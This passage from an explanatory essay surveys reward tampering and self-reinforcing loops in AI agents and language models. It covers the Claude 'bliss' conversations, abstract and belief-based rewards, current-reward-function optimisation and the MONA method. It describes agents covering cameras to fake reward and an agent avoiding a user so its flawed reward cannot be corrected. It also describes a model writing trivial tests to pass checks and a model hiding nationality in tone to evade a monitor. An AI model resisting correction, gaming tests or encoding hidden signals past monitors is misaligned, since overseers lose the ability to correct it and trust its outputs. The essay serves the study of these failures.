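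The pattern depended largely on the model. GPT-5 and o3 chose projects in all six of their runs, and Claude Opus 4.1 chose philosophy in all three. Low randomness settings probably explain some of this consistency, because they tend to make a model start the same way each time. They can't explain all the results, since Grok 4 ran at zero randomness and still showed each pattern once.

Feeding outputs back as inputs didn't trap these agents within ten cycles. Szeider's monitor, which warned an agent when its reflections became too similar, rarely went off. Longer runs might turn out differently. The agents also had something of a task, because the prompt described them as "designed for continuous exploration" and told them to choose what to explore. That may have encouraged the projects and the philosophy.

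### How text can reinforce itself

Language models can also get stuck repeating themselves with no reward at all. In *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact* (2025), two models took turns replying to each other from a seed sentence, with no instructions or shared memory, and many of the conversations became repetitive. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026), a single model listing constellations gave the name Volans for every entry from 48 to 88.

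A language model bases each new token on the text so far, including its own output. According to *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026), once a model starts repeating content, it quickly becomes more likely to repeat it again, and some of its internal circuits promote copying. For example, if a model has a 50% chance of moving on after it first repeats a phrase, and each further repetition halves that chance, it has about a 29% chance of repeating the phrase forever. If the chance stayed at 50%, the model would be certain to move on eventually.

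This is a livelock that no reward sustains. The rough test for telling reward-driven loops from ordinary bugs is to set every reward to zero, which would change nothing here.

### Conversations that drifted into bliss

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 describes the best-known loop in unattended language models. Anthropic connected two copies of the model and gave them open-ended prompts such as "You have complete freedom". In 90–100% of conversations, the copies soon began discussing consciousness or their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by 30 turns most conversations had reached themes such as cosmic unity. Many included Sanskrit, strings of emoji or blank space presented as silence.

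Anthropic counted words and emoji in 200 conversations of 30 turns. "Consciousness" appeared in all of them, about 96 times each on average, and "eternal" appeared about 54 times. Some averages are misleading. A spiral emoji appeared about 3,000 times, an average of 15 per conversation, but 2,725 of those were in a single conversation that came close to pure repetition. It never appeared in most of the others.

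Even in automated safety tests that gave the model a task or role, about 13% of interactions drifted into the same state within 50 turns. Anthropic says it did not intentionally train the model to behave this way.

Anthropic gives the 90–100% figure only for the turn to philosophy, and says that "most" conversations later moved on to spiritual themes. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, misapply the figure by describing more than 90% of the conversations as going from philosophy through gratitude to symbolic communication.

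Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, repeated the experiment with seven models in 60-message conversations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B reached the bliss state in the first half of the conversation and stayed there. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly did not. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also acted as the judge, sorting each conversation into one of six phases, the last of which was bliss. This scale can show whether a conversation reached bliss, but it would be poor at identifying other kinds of loop.

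Lopez-Sola and colleagues suggest that the state comes from the dynamics of dialogue and not from any particular model. Their results support only part of this. The state isn't unique to Claude, but the choice of model clearly matters, since three of the seven models mostly avoided it, including one Claude model. Similarly, Ko and Geiping found that debates between copies of the same model tended to end in a style characteristic of that model, even when neither copy had to argue for a side.

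In one possible explanation, summarised by Ko and Geiping, each copy replies with a slightly stronger version of the other's positive tone. If every message were 5% more effusive than the last, the tone would be about 19 times as strong after 60 messages, whereas with a 5% decrease per message it would fall to about 5% of its starting strength. A small difference between models could therefore lead to very different endings. This explanation fits the results but is unproven. Researchers could test it by inserting a neutral message partway through and measuring how quickly the conversation returned to bliss.

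Reward may have contributed indirectly. Anthropic trained Claude with human feedback and chose character traits for it, which could have made warm replies more likely. But during the conversations, the copies received no reward and their weights didn't change, so they had nothing like the rat's pedal. The tendency of text to reinforce itself could be enough to explain what they wrote.

### Joyful words and evidence of pleasure

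None of these experiments shows that a model feels pleasure. A high self-grade is a number, and a model trained on human writing can produce joyful text whether or not it feels anything. Anthropic cautions that it trained its models to be helpful rather than to report their internal states accurately, and that a model could have negative welfare even if it seems cheerful.

Szeider asked each of the six models to rate the experience evident in the agents' records, from 1 for none to 10 for a full human level. Ratings of the same record could range from 1 to 9, depending on the model. GPT-5 gave its own records an average of 1, while Gemini 2.5 Pro gave its own 8.3. In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025), simple prompts that directed a single model's attention to its own processing were enough to produce reports of experience.

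The bliss conversations also provide little evidence of wanting. Olds's rats showed wanting by pressing the pedal, and they crossed an electrified grid to get back to it. When Anthropic let the copies end a conversation whenever they liked, they typically did so after about seven turns. By then they had discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but the spiritual stage usually had not begun.

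## Rewards defined over a model of the world

A language model that inflates its own grades and a robot that covers its camera both increase their reward by changing a signal it depends on. One remedy is an abstract reward, which scores what the agent's model represents as true of the world instead of the raw signal. A cleaning robot with such a reward would get credit if the floor was clean, but not if its camera was only seeing a picture of a clean floor.

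### A room, a spill and a covered camera

Suppose a spill appears each morning in one of a room's four corners, and cleaners leave the floor spotless every night. A robot has time to mop one corner before noon, and mopping works nine times in ten. The robot can also tape a photograph of a clean floor over its camera.

| Average daily score at noon | Camera clear | Camera covered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 if the image shows a clean floor | 0.9 | 1 |
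| The model's probability that the floor is clean | 0.9 | 0.225 |

A robot scored on its camera image does best by taping the photograph over the camera, but a robot scored on its model's estimate of the floor does not, because the model includes the photograph. With the camera covered, the robot has to guess which corner to mop and guesses right one day in four, so the chance of a clean floor under the model is 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225, whatever the photograph shows.

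Hibbard proposed utility functions of this kind in 2012 as an answer to the delusion box. His agent begins by learning a model. It looks for the program q that best explains h, its history of actions and observations:

q = the program with the highest P(h | q) · ρ(q)

Here P(h | q) is the probability that the program would have produced those observations in response to those actions, and ρ(q) is a prior weight that favours short programs. The agent then computes utility from the program's internal states:

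u(h) = the sum over all z of P(z | h, q) · u_q(h, z)

Each z is one possible sequence of internal states, such as the condition of the floor from hour to hour, and u_q is the score for that sequence. The history has to include the robot's actions, because without a record that the robot taped up the photograph, the model would not disregard the image.

One of Hibbard's examples shows why a model learned only from images would include a floor. Three hidden on-off variables run through a seven-step cycle, with a 1% chance of an upset at each step. The agent gets readings of two of them and can overwrite both readings. When it overwrites them for a few steps and then stops, the readings usually show the cycle at the point it would have reached anyway. The overwritten readings could not have tracked the cycle, so the simplest adequate program includes hidden variables that keep changing while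 the readings are overwritten. Similarly, a robot that takes down the photograph and finds yesterday's furniture still in place has evidence of a room behind the picture.

In his other example, a variable holds its value for four steps and is then redrawn at random. The agent scores 1 each time it correctly guesses the next value. An agent that watches the variable guesses correctly on three steps out of four and half the time on the fourth, so it averages 0.875. If it overwrites what it sees, its average falls to 0.5.

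Altering the inputs doesn't raise the score in these examples because the image isn't part of the score. It lowers the score only when the agent needs to see. If the spill always appeared in the same corner, the robot could mop without looking and score 0.9 with or without the photograph. Hibbard acknowledges this limit, which applies to any predictable world that the agent has finished learning. He argues from examples and doesn't offer a general proof.

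### How a designer points at the floor

The designer has to write the utility function before the model exists. Hibbard proposes writing a specification, such as a description or a set of pictures, that the agent later matches to a structure in the model. The agent spends an initial period learning about its environment and then switches to the utility function it was built for. In the example with the seven-step cycle, the specification is "the environment variable that is not observed", and only one variable fits. A real specification might refer to the health of a particular person.

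The match can fail because nothing in the model fits the specification, or because several things do. Hibbard thinks designers will know enough about the physical world to avoid both problems, and he leaves the matching to pattern-recognition algorithms.

Most of the difficulty is in getting the agent to attach reward to the right variable in its model. The robot's model might contain one variable for "the floor is clean" and another for "the floor looks clean". The two agree whenever the camera is clear, so a thousand ordinary photographs of clean floors fit both equally well. If the agent picks the second as the source of reward, it can again get reward by covering the camera. To distinguish the two, the designer needs examples from times when the camera was covered and someone checked the floor independently. The same ambiguity caused the problem with Cohen's box and camera.

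The task is even harder if the model is a neural network, which may not represent the floor with any single number. Everitt and Hutter give this as a main drawback of hand-written utility functions. Byrnes's idea of neutralising a planner's concept of its reward signal has the same problem.

A correct match can also leave a loophole if the concept depends on people. Suppose "clean" means whatever satisfies the room's owner. The robot could then persuade the owner to enjoy dirt. Hibbard calls this corrupting the reward generator in his book *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*. He proposes a utility function that evaluates outcomes at one time from the perspective of people at another time. The robot would judge Tuesday's floor by the owner's standards on Monday, so changing the owner's mind on Tuesday would gain it nothing. However, the robot would also ignore an honest change of mind until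 the reference date moved forward.

### Reward as evidence about what someone wants

Everitt and Hutter wanted to avoid writing the utility function by hand. In their method, value reinforcement learning, the agent doesn't know the true utility function and uses reward as evidence about it. A judge, such as the room's owner, looks at the result of the agent's action and gives a reward equal to that result's true utility. The agent sees this reward only through a sensor that it may have altered.

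Treating reward as evidence doesn't help by itself. Everitt and Hutter show this with a chess-playing agent, and the same numbers can be used for the room example. Suppose there are books on the desk, and the robot's model gives a probability of 2/3 that the owner wants them there and 1/3 that the owner wants them gone. Leaving them is worth 0 either way. Clearing them away is worth −1 if the owner wants them there and +1 if not, for an average of −1/3, so the robot should leave them alone.

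Suppose a robot can clear the books off its owner's desk and also jam its reward sensor at +1. The only hypothesis that fits a reward of +1 for a cleared desk is that the owner wanted the books gone. The robot predicts that it will reach this conclusion, so it values the plan at +1 and carries it out. Everitt and Hutter prove that an agent that infers its owner's wishes from reward in this way values every action exactly as an ordinary reward-maximising agent does.

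They therefore restrict the agent's actions. The agent makes two forecasts of the reward in each state. B is its forecast of what the sensor will read, including the effect of any tampering. C is its forecast of what an accurate reward would be, given its present beliefs about the true utility function. The agent may take an action only if B and C give the same probability for every reward in every state that could follow.

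Jamming the sensor fails this test because the robot would be certain to read +1, but it gives a reward of +1 from an unjammed sensor a probability of only 1/3. Clearing the desk without touching the sensor passes, and so does leaving the desk alone. The robot leaves the desk alone because the expected reward for that is 0, compared with −1/3 for clearing it.

The theorem is that, among permitted actions, the agent's value for action a reduces to

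V(a) = the sum over all s and u of B(s | a) · C(u) · u(s)

where s is a state that might follow, u is a possible utility function and C(u) is its present probability. The reward has dropped out. In Bayes' rule, the agent divides by C's forecast of the reward to update its belief in u, and then multiplies by B's forecast to average over the rewards it might see. If the forecasts match, they cancel, and the agent's expected belief after the reward equals its belief before it. The agent can still learn from the reward that actually arrives. Deciding to open a fridge tells you nothing about whether there is milk inside, but looking in does.

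Unlike a list of forbidden actions, this rule doesn't require the designer to locate the sensor in the robot's model or foresee how the robot might jam it. A program only has to compare two sets of probabilities.

The theorem assumes a good deal, however:

- B and C already agree in every state where the sensor is honest.
- At least one action passes the test.
- The agent takes a single action and receives a single reward. Everitt and Hutter leave longer sequences to future work.

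They also assume that an agent with no incentive to tamper won't do so by accident. The test doesn't catch every altered sensor. If the robot's beliefs about the books were evenly split, a sensor that swapped +1 and −1 would leave the forecasts unchanged and pass. The robot would then learn the opposite of what the owner wanted. The rule doesn't prevent this swap, although the robot has no incentive to make it.

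In a toy experiment, Everitt and Hutter gave an agent 20 states (five situations with four sensor conditions each), seven possible rewards and ten candidate utility functions. The agent worked out C from its reward forecasts in two states that the designers knew to be honest. An ordinary agent always chose a state where the sensor was stuck at the maximum of 3. Under most settings, only states with an honest sensor passed the restricted agent's test. This confirms the algebra, but the agent knew exactly what every action did, so the result is little evidence about an agent that has to learn its world.

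The hardest candidate utility function to rule out is "the owner wants the sensor to read high", because it fits every reward the agent could see, tampered with or not. Everitt and Hutter suggest that such functions might start with too little weight to matter, which moves Cohen's problem into the agent's prior beliefs.

### Judging the future by the present reward function

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* treats tampering with the reward function and tampering with its input as separate problems. A robot tampers with the function if it edits its scoring code, and with the input if it tapes a photograph in front of its camera but leaves the code unchanged.

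A simple change removes the incentive to edit the code. When an ordinary agent compares plans, it scores each future state with whatever reward function it will have by then. If R(s; f) is the reward for state s under function f, it maximises

R(s₁; f₁) + R(s₂; f₂) + R(s₃; f₃) + …

A plan to install a more generous function therefore looks excellent. The alternative is to score every future state with the function that the agent has now:

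R(s₁; f₀) + R(s₂; f₀) + R(s₃; f₀) + …

The agent judges possible futures by its present reward function, which gives a dirty floor 0 even in a future where a new function would give it 1,000. Everitt and colleagues call this current-reward-function optimisation and trace the idea to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. As with Byrnes's planner and the wire, the worry is that the agent will also refuse correction.

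Everitt and colleagues show that this depends on what the agent assumes about its own later choices. In their example, an agent on a grid pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the reward function starts out rewarding rocks by mistake. A user standing on the grid will correct the function if the agent passes by. The agent can also step on tiles that change the function directly.

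| How the agent plans | What it does | What it collects |
|---|---|---|
| Scores the future with future functions | Sets the function to reward both | Rocks and diamonds |
| Uses the present function and expects any new function to change its later choices | Avoids the user and the tiles | Rocks |
| Uses the present function and plans as if its later choices would never change | Ignores the tiles and doesn't avoid the user | Diamonds, after the correction |

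The agent in the second row resists having its mistake corrected, because a corrected agent would stop collecting rocks. The agent in the last row stays open to correction because it makes a false assumption about itself. But it would be equally indifferent to an accident that damaged its reward function, so a designer has to choose between protecting the function and keeping it easy to change.

The result also requires that the reward function affect the world only through the agent's actions. For instance, if other agents could read its reward function, the agent might rewrite the function to convince them that it would cooperate. Hibbard proves a related result, that his agent won't replace its own utility function, assuming that the environment can't read or alter the agent's program and that the agent changes itself only for a strict improvement.

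A more flexible agent would keep learning what its users want without influencing it. In one version discussed by Everitt and colleagues, the agent uses the reward function that the user would have chosen if the agent had followed some fixed, harmless policy. The cleaning robot might try to work out what its owner would have chosen if the robot had stayed in its dock all day, so it would gain nothing by persuading the owner to like dirt. It would still have an incentive to learn more about the owner's preferences, though, and might do so unpleasantly, for example by interrogating the owner.

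Current-reward-function optimisation doesn't stop the robot from covering its camera with a photograph, because the current reward function assigns the photograph the maximum reward and would continue to do so. To remove the incentive to tamper with the input as well, Everitt and colleagues combine this method with Hibbard's idea and feed the agent's beliefs into the reward function instead of its observations.

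### Whether the planner can corrupt the model instead

When an agent's reward depends on its beliefs, it may be able to gain reward by altering them. The simplest danger, though, is a change in how the beliefs are stored. One version of a model might record 90% confidence that a floor is clean as (0.9, 0.1), and a retrained version might record it as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function written for the old version would then reward the agent for believing the floor is dirty. Under assumptions like those above, an agent that judges plans by its present model has no incentive to cause such a change, but ordinary retraining still could.

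A planner can also keep its model accurate and look for states that the reward function scores wrongly. Suppose the robot spreads a white sheet over the whole floor. Its model correctly represents a sheet with a spill underneath, but a crude reward function might score the unbroken white surface as a clean floor. Everitt and colleagues accept that agents could game a belief-based reward in this way. Representation hacking also raises the reward, but it does so by distorting the model itself.

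The model may also leave out things that matter to the task. If an agent trains its model only to predict observations, nothing in the training pushes the model to represent dirt that stays hidden from the camera under a sofa. Everitt and colleagues suggest withholding reward until the agent has made it clear that the task is done, which would give a robot a reason to move the sofa.

They also describe a reward function that can't go wrong in this way. It is computed from the whole history of actions and observations, and it gives a reward only if the agent has followed one particular correct policy. In one small grid, that policy would be to step up, step right and stop. The function proves that a solution exists, but a designer who could write it could program the policy directly, without any learning.

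### Evaluators on separate hardware

An undated web essay, *Can We Create Inherently Friendly Superintelligence?*, proposes to protect the evaluation physically. The agent's upper level would model possible futures. Its lower level would consist of many evaluators, each scoring one part of the world on hardware separate from the upper level and from the other evaluators. The essay calls the evaluators somatic markers, after the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio's theory that bodily feelings guide human decisions.

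When the upper level considers an action, it sends the evaluators a model of the world that would result. They return scores, and the upper level looks for the future whose scores have the best total and are reasonably balanced. Only the developers can change the evaluators, and the upper level can't inspect how they work. The evaluators would take their standards from an analysis of human history in light of modern universal values.

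This is close to the layered agent with a reward module and a planner, with a wall between the two. The wall would make the scoring code harder to edit, but it would not protect the input, because the upper level writes the descriptions that the evaluators score. A planner that gained from flattering forecasts could describe every plan as ending in a clean room. The evaluators also score incoming data, so a designer could compare their scores for the forecast and the outcome, but a covered camera would defeat that check. Even with honest forecasts, a planner that searches through enough futures will tend to find ones that the evaluators overrate.

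The essay therefore doesn't support its claim that the design reliably solves alignment. It reports no experiments, and the tests it suggests mostly concern reasoning, such as whether the system adapts to new tasks or explains its choices. A useful test would reward the upper level for high scores and count how often bad outcomes received them. Everitt and colleagues also doubt that isolating or encrypting the reward process would keep working as agents become more capable.

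### Limiting how far ahead reward counts

Abstract rewards need a reward function that can tell good states from bad ones. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, take a different approach and try to make a flawed reward less dangerous. Their method, whose name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, trains an agent to choose whatever maximises

immediate reward + approval

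for the current step alone. Approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the step will help later on. The overseer has to predict this and must not wait to see how things turn out.

Taping the photograph over the camera takes several steps, since the robot must fetch tape, reach the camera and stick the picture down. In ordinary training, fetching the tape is valuable because it leads to a later reward for a perfect image. Under MONA, the robot gets credit for fetching tape only if the overseer sees a reason for it, so the overseer can withhold approval without recognising the plan to cover the camera.

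Farquhar and colleagues tested this in a grid world. An agent was supposed to push one box into a hole, while a camera watched the hole and ended the episode when a box went in. The agent earned 1 for each box and lost 0.01 per step. If it first blocked the camera with a box, it could push both boxes in. The reward for the second box offset the penalty for up to 100 extra steps, and an agent trained with a long enough horizon learned to block the camera. The MONA agent pushed in one box and stopped.

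Overseeing was easy in this test because the researchers computed the approval from a policy that already behaved correctly. When they added noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well. Even with a lot of noise, the agent performed well without cheating at some intermediate horizon, but a designer who couldn't recognise the cheat would have trouble finding that horizon.

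Two further experiments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model from 2024. In one, the model wrote ten test cases for a programming problem, then wrote code to pass them, and earned reward for valid tests and for code that passed. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as ones that all had the same answer, which poor code could pass. The model trained with MONA earned less of the measured reward but did better on hidden, high-quality tests. The researchers ran each method ten times.

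In the other, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the summary. In the artificial data, nationality always determined the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow indicated it only 70% of the time. Ordinary training taught the model to signal nationality through its tone. It described the same finances favourably for a Welsh teacher and more doubtfully for an English one. A monitor that penalised any mention of nationality rarely flagged the summaries. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the forms, the ordinary model's performance fell sharply and the MONA model's did not.

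In the loan experiment, the researchers once accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the ordinary model still hid them. Farquhar and colleagues think the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before training. The experiment therefore shows hidden coding, but not that pressure from the monitor produced it.

MONA stops working if approval depends on results. In another version of the loan task, the researchers had a frozen copy of the model make a decision from each summary and used the outcome as approval. The agent soon learned to steer the frozen copy through tone. MONA also doesn't prevent cheating that takes a single step. If the robot's hand is already on the camera, covering it earns the reward immediately.

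In the button example, whether a MONA agent starts the task depends on the overseer. Pressing the button gives an immediate reward of 1, and the first step of the task gives none. The agent will start the task only if the overseer's approval for that step exceeds the approval for pressing the button by more than 1. Without approval, it presses the button forever. The agent also has an incentive to influence the approval it gets for the present step, for example by making a bad action sound wise.

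Farquhar and colleagues expect the method to reduce performance, because the agent won't learn good plans that its overseer can't appreciate. They proposed it for systems whose plans people can no longer follow, and did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025.

### The noisy television

An agent can exploit an abstract reward without corrupting its model or its senses. Curiosity-driven agents are the standard example. Designers often base such an agent's reward on its model's prediction errors instead of an external score, so that the agent explores places it doesn't yet understand.

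Rewarding an agent for its prediction error causes trouble when something can't be predicted. If the error in predicting an unfamiliar corridor starts at 1 and halves with each visit, the total reward from the corridor can never exceed 2. But if a screen shows a dot that is on or off at random, the best prediction is 0.5, which leaves a squared error of 0.25 every time. After eight looks, the screen has given as much reward as the corridor ever could, and it continues to give 0.25 with each look.

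In 2018, Yuri Burda and colleagues added a television to a simulated maze and gave agents rewarded for surprise an action that changed the channel. The television greatly slowed the agents' progress towards the goal, although some still learned to reach it reliably after long training. An agent that stays in front of the screen is in a self-stimulating loop, and its reward is exactly what the designer specified. Rewarding information gained instead of surprise removes the attraction, as with Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeking agent.

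If a designer rewards a cleaning robot for each act of cleaning instead of for a clean floor, the robot can earn more by making messes. It mops up a spill, tips over its bucket and mops again. If each round takes ten minutes, it can clean the floor 48 times in an eight-hour day. Better measurement of curiosity wouldn't prevent this, and neither would an accurate model of the floor or an unobstructed camera, because the robot really does clean the floor each time.

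## Rewards that cancel around a loop or fade with satisfaction

The cleaning robot that tips over its own bucket is imaginary, but two older programs did much the same thing. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a program to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal 1,000 metres away. The goal was too far for an untrained program to reach by chance, so they added rewards for progress along the way, a method called shaping. The program earned a reward for moving towards the goal and lost nothing for moving away, so it learned to ride in a loop and collect the reward on every approach.

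Suppose, for example, that each metre of approach earns 1 point and the bicycle rides in a circle 30 metres across, far from the goal. Half of each lap brings it about 30 metres closer and earns 30 points, and the other half loses none. After 34 laps it has 1,020 points, more than the 1,000 it would get for riding straight to the goal. Randløv and Alstrøm eventually got the bicycle to its goal. About 20 years later, other researchers used better learning algorithms to teach a single agent the task without shaping.

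OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the boat that circled instead of racing. OpenAI had assumed that the score in the game, CoastRunners, would reflect finishing the race, but only hitting targets earned points. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, yet on average the agent scored 20% more than human players.

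### Charging for the way back

The bicycle could return to where it started and keep everything it had earned. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known bugs in shaping to bonuses of this kind and worked out which bonuses are safe. Their method gives every state a number called its potential, written Φ (phi), which is higher for states that look closer to success. The bonus for a move, as the lecture notes *Inverse RL* write it, is

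bonus = γΦ(next state) − Φ(present state)

where γ is the agent's discount factor. The agent gets this bonus on top of its ordinary reward.

Suppose the bicycle can ride in a loop through three places, A, B and C. B is 5 metres closer to the goal than A, and C is 8 metres closer than A, so the potentials of A, B and C are 0, 5 and 8.

| Move | Bonus for approach only | Potential-based, γ = 1 | Potential-based, γ = 0.9 |
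|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 5 | 5 | 4.5 |
| B to C | 3 | 3 | 2.2 |
| C to A | 0 | −8 | −8 |
| Value of one lap from A | 8 | 0 | 0 |

Without discounting, the three potential-based bonuses add up to zero. With γ at 0.9, the agent counts the second bonus at 90% and the third at 81%, so the lap's total is still 4.5 + 1.98 − 6.48 = 0.

The same cancellation happens on any route. Each potential along the way enters the sum twice, once as a gain on arrival and once as a loss on departure. After n moves, all that remains is

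γⁿΦ(last state) − Φ(first state).

If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the first term approaches zero as the agent continues. The total is then −Φ(first state) whatever the agent does, and adding the same amount to every plan can't change which plan is best.

A designer can easily forget the discount factor in the formula. With Φ(next) − Φ(present) and an agent with γ at 0.9, the lap would be worth 5 + 2.7 − 6.48 = 1.22, because the loss comes last and is discounted most. If the bicycle falls over at C and the run ends there, it never loses the 8 it gained on the way. Setting the potential to zero at every ending fixes this.

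### What the theorem protects

The theorem guarantees that a potential-based bonus never changes which policies are best, whatever the environment. Ng and colleagues also prove that any other kind of added bonus may lead to a worse policy, unless the designer knows more about the environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the result by describing every change to a reward function that leaves the best policies the same.

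Even with this guarantee, the agent may not find the best policy. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with these bonuses makes the same updates as a learner without them that starts with the potentials added to its value estimates. The potentials therefore act as a first guess at how good each state is, which speeds up learning if it is accurate and otherwise has to be corrected through experience.

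The agent with the button planned only five steps ahead. With γ at 0.99, it valued the button at 4.9 and the better task, which took eight steps, at nothing. Suppose the designer adds a potential that rises by 1.5 with each step of the task. The planner now values five steps of the task at about 7.1, more than the button, so it starts the task. But if the button gave 2 per press, pressing it would be the best policy, and no potential could change that.

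The boat has a similar problem. DeepMind (2020) uses it as an example of shaping that changes the best policy, treating the target points as a bonus added to the real aim of finishing the race. This fairly describes what the designers wanted, but in the game the points were the whole reward. A potential based on progress around the course would add no net reward over a full circle of the lagoon, and the boat would still earn the points for three targets on each lap. The designer would have to replace the points with a reward for finishing and then use a potential to guide the boat there.

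The same fix could work for the cleaning robot. If it gets a reward for a clean floor at the end of the day and a potential-based bonus for cleanliness in the meantime, tipping over the bucket loses about as much reward as mopping up gains. Its 48 rounds of spilling and mopping would then earn almost nothing.

### Rewards that fade as a need is met

Another way to limit repetition is to make the reward itself shrink as the agent gets more of it. Food becomes less attractive to someone who has just eaten, and Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, turned this into a formula. Each internal quantity, such as blood sugar or temperature, has a set point. The agent's drive D measures how far all its quantities are from their set points:

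D = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

Here h₁ is the current level of the first quantity, h₁* is its set point, and n and m control the shape of the curve. The reward for an outcome is the drive before it minus the drive after it.

Suppose a robot has one need, which is 4 units below its set point, and each dose of fuel supplies 1 unit. With n = 4 and m = 2, the drive for a single need is the square of the shortfall.

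| Dose | Distance from set point afterwards | Drive afterwards | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any | 4 | 16 | |
| First | 3 | 9 | 7 |
| Second | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Third | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Fourth | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Fifth | 1 too much | 1 | −1 |

The fifth dose makes things worse, so the robot has a reason to stop, which it never had with the button that always gave 1.

This reward is closely related to Ng's bonuses. If the potential Φ is the negative of the drive, the reward for each step is Φ(next) − Φ(present). A robot loses 16 in reward as it runs down from full to empty and gains 16 as it refills. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025) also note the connection in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, a review of work on this idea.

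There are two differences. Ng's potentials only supplement another reward, whereas here the change in drive is the whole reward. Keramati and Gutkin's formula also leaves out the discount factor that Ng's includes, and this is what gives the agent a preference. With the factor included, every endless plan would be worth the same and the agent would have no reason to eat. Without it, the discounted total works out as

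D(start) − (1 − γ) × (D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

where D₁, D₂ and so on are the drives after each step. The agent can't change its starting drive, so it gets the most reward by keeping its later drives low. This is Keramati and Gutkin's main result, that seeking reward and keeping the body stable are the same goal.

The formula also shows why the agent won't starve itself for the pleasure of eating. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the drive is 10 when hungry and 0 when full. A hungry agent that eats and then stays full gets 10. If it instead alternates forever between eating and going hungry, it gets only about 5.3. If the agent starts out full, it loses 10 by getting hungry and gains only 9 from the meal afterwards.

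Discounting makes the short-sighted button presser worse, but Keramati and Gutkin argue that here it is necessary. They compare the drive to height on a hill walk between a fixed start and finish. Without discounting, the climbs and descents add up to the same total on every route, so a plan that nearly kills the animal would be worth as much as a comfortable one that ends in the same state. Discounting favors reaching the set point early and staying there. A designer who didn't want an impatient machine could get a similar result by penalizing the agent for its drive at every step.

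An agent with this reward can act before it is in need. Keramati and Gutkin describe an experiment in which animals received daily injections of ethanol, which lowers body temperature, always after the same cue. Over eight days the drop gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the experimenters gave the cue without the ethanol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agent learned the same response, because warming up in advance kept its total deviation lower.

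Yoshida and colleagues also point out that the agent avoids risk. In the table, two certain doses are worth 12, while an even chance of four or none is worth 8. They suggest designs in which an agent can predict its own needs but has to learn where to find food, which would suit the layered agent well. They present the approach as a way for machines to learn without an externally defined reward, but someone still has to choose the set points, and bad ones would cause the same trouble as a badly chosen score.

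### A robot with hunger, thirst and a pleasure hormone

In *Hedonic quality or reward?*, Lewis and Cañamero (2016) used a physical robot to test whether pleasure helps only when it reflects a need. They put a Nao, a small humanoid robot, in an arena two metres square with red balls for food and green balls for drink. Its energy and hydration deficits each grew by 0.4 a second, and the robot "died" if either reached 100. Each bite or sip reduced the matching deficit by 10, and the balls never ran out.

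The robot didn't learn from reward at all. It acted on whichever motivation was stronger, calculated as

motivation = deficit + deficit × α × size of the matching ball in view.

Pleasure acted through a parameter, α, which set how strongly the sight of a ball attracted the robot. In one condition, α depended on a simulated hormone that surged when a deficit began to fall and then faded with a half-life of about three seconds. In the others, α stayed fixed at a low, medium or high value. Lewis and Cañamero compare these fixed levels to the effect of a drug or a pathological condition, because nothing the robot did could change them.

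In the first set of experiments, food and drink were plentiful and easy to see. In the second, all the food was on one side of the arena and all the drink on the other, and a box in the middle hid each side from the other. Each condition had ten runs of up to six minutes. The table gives average discomfort, on a scale where 100 means death.

| Pleasure | Discomfort, easy arena | Discomfort, divided arena | Deaths, divided arena |
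|---|---|---|---|
| Low, fixed | 49.8 | 65.7 | 9 of 10 |
| Medium, fixed | 33.3 | 52.8 | 2 of 10 |
| High, fixed | 27.1 | 50.6 | 4 of 10 |
| Rises when a need is relieved | 39.7 | 61.9 | 5 of 10 |

No robot died in the easy arena, and robots with more pleasure had less discomfort. In the divided arena, robots with low pleasure left each ball too soon, and both deficits gradually rose. High pleasure gave the lowest average discomfort but apparently more deaths than medium pleasure, because a robot that stayed at the food let its thirst approach the limit. Pleasure tied to need did not perform best in either arena, but Lewis and Cañamero point out that they hadn't tuned it, and that it let the robot persist with the ball it was using without being so easily distracted by others.

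The third set made drink scarce, with six food balls and two drink balls. All the robots had the need-related hormone, and some also got an extra surge of pleasure from eating or from drinking, regardless of how much it reduced their deficits. Four of the ten robots without the extra pleasure died, compared with one of the ten that got it from drinking and three of the ten that got it from eating. With ten runs each, a gap as large as four deaths to one would arise by chance about 30% of the time. Average discomfort also fell, from 57.6 without the extra pleasure to 50.1 when it came from drinking and 52.2 when it came from eating. The drop with pleasure from eating surprised Lewis and Cañamero, who attributed this to the robot eating for longer, becoming thirstier, and then drinking for longer when it reached the drink.

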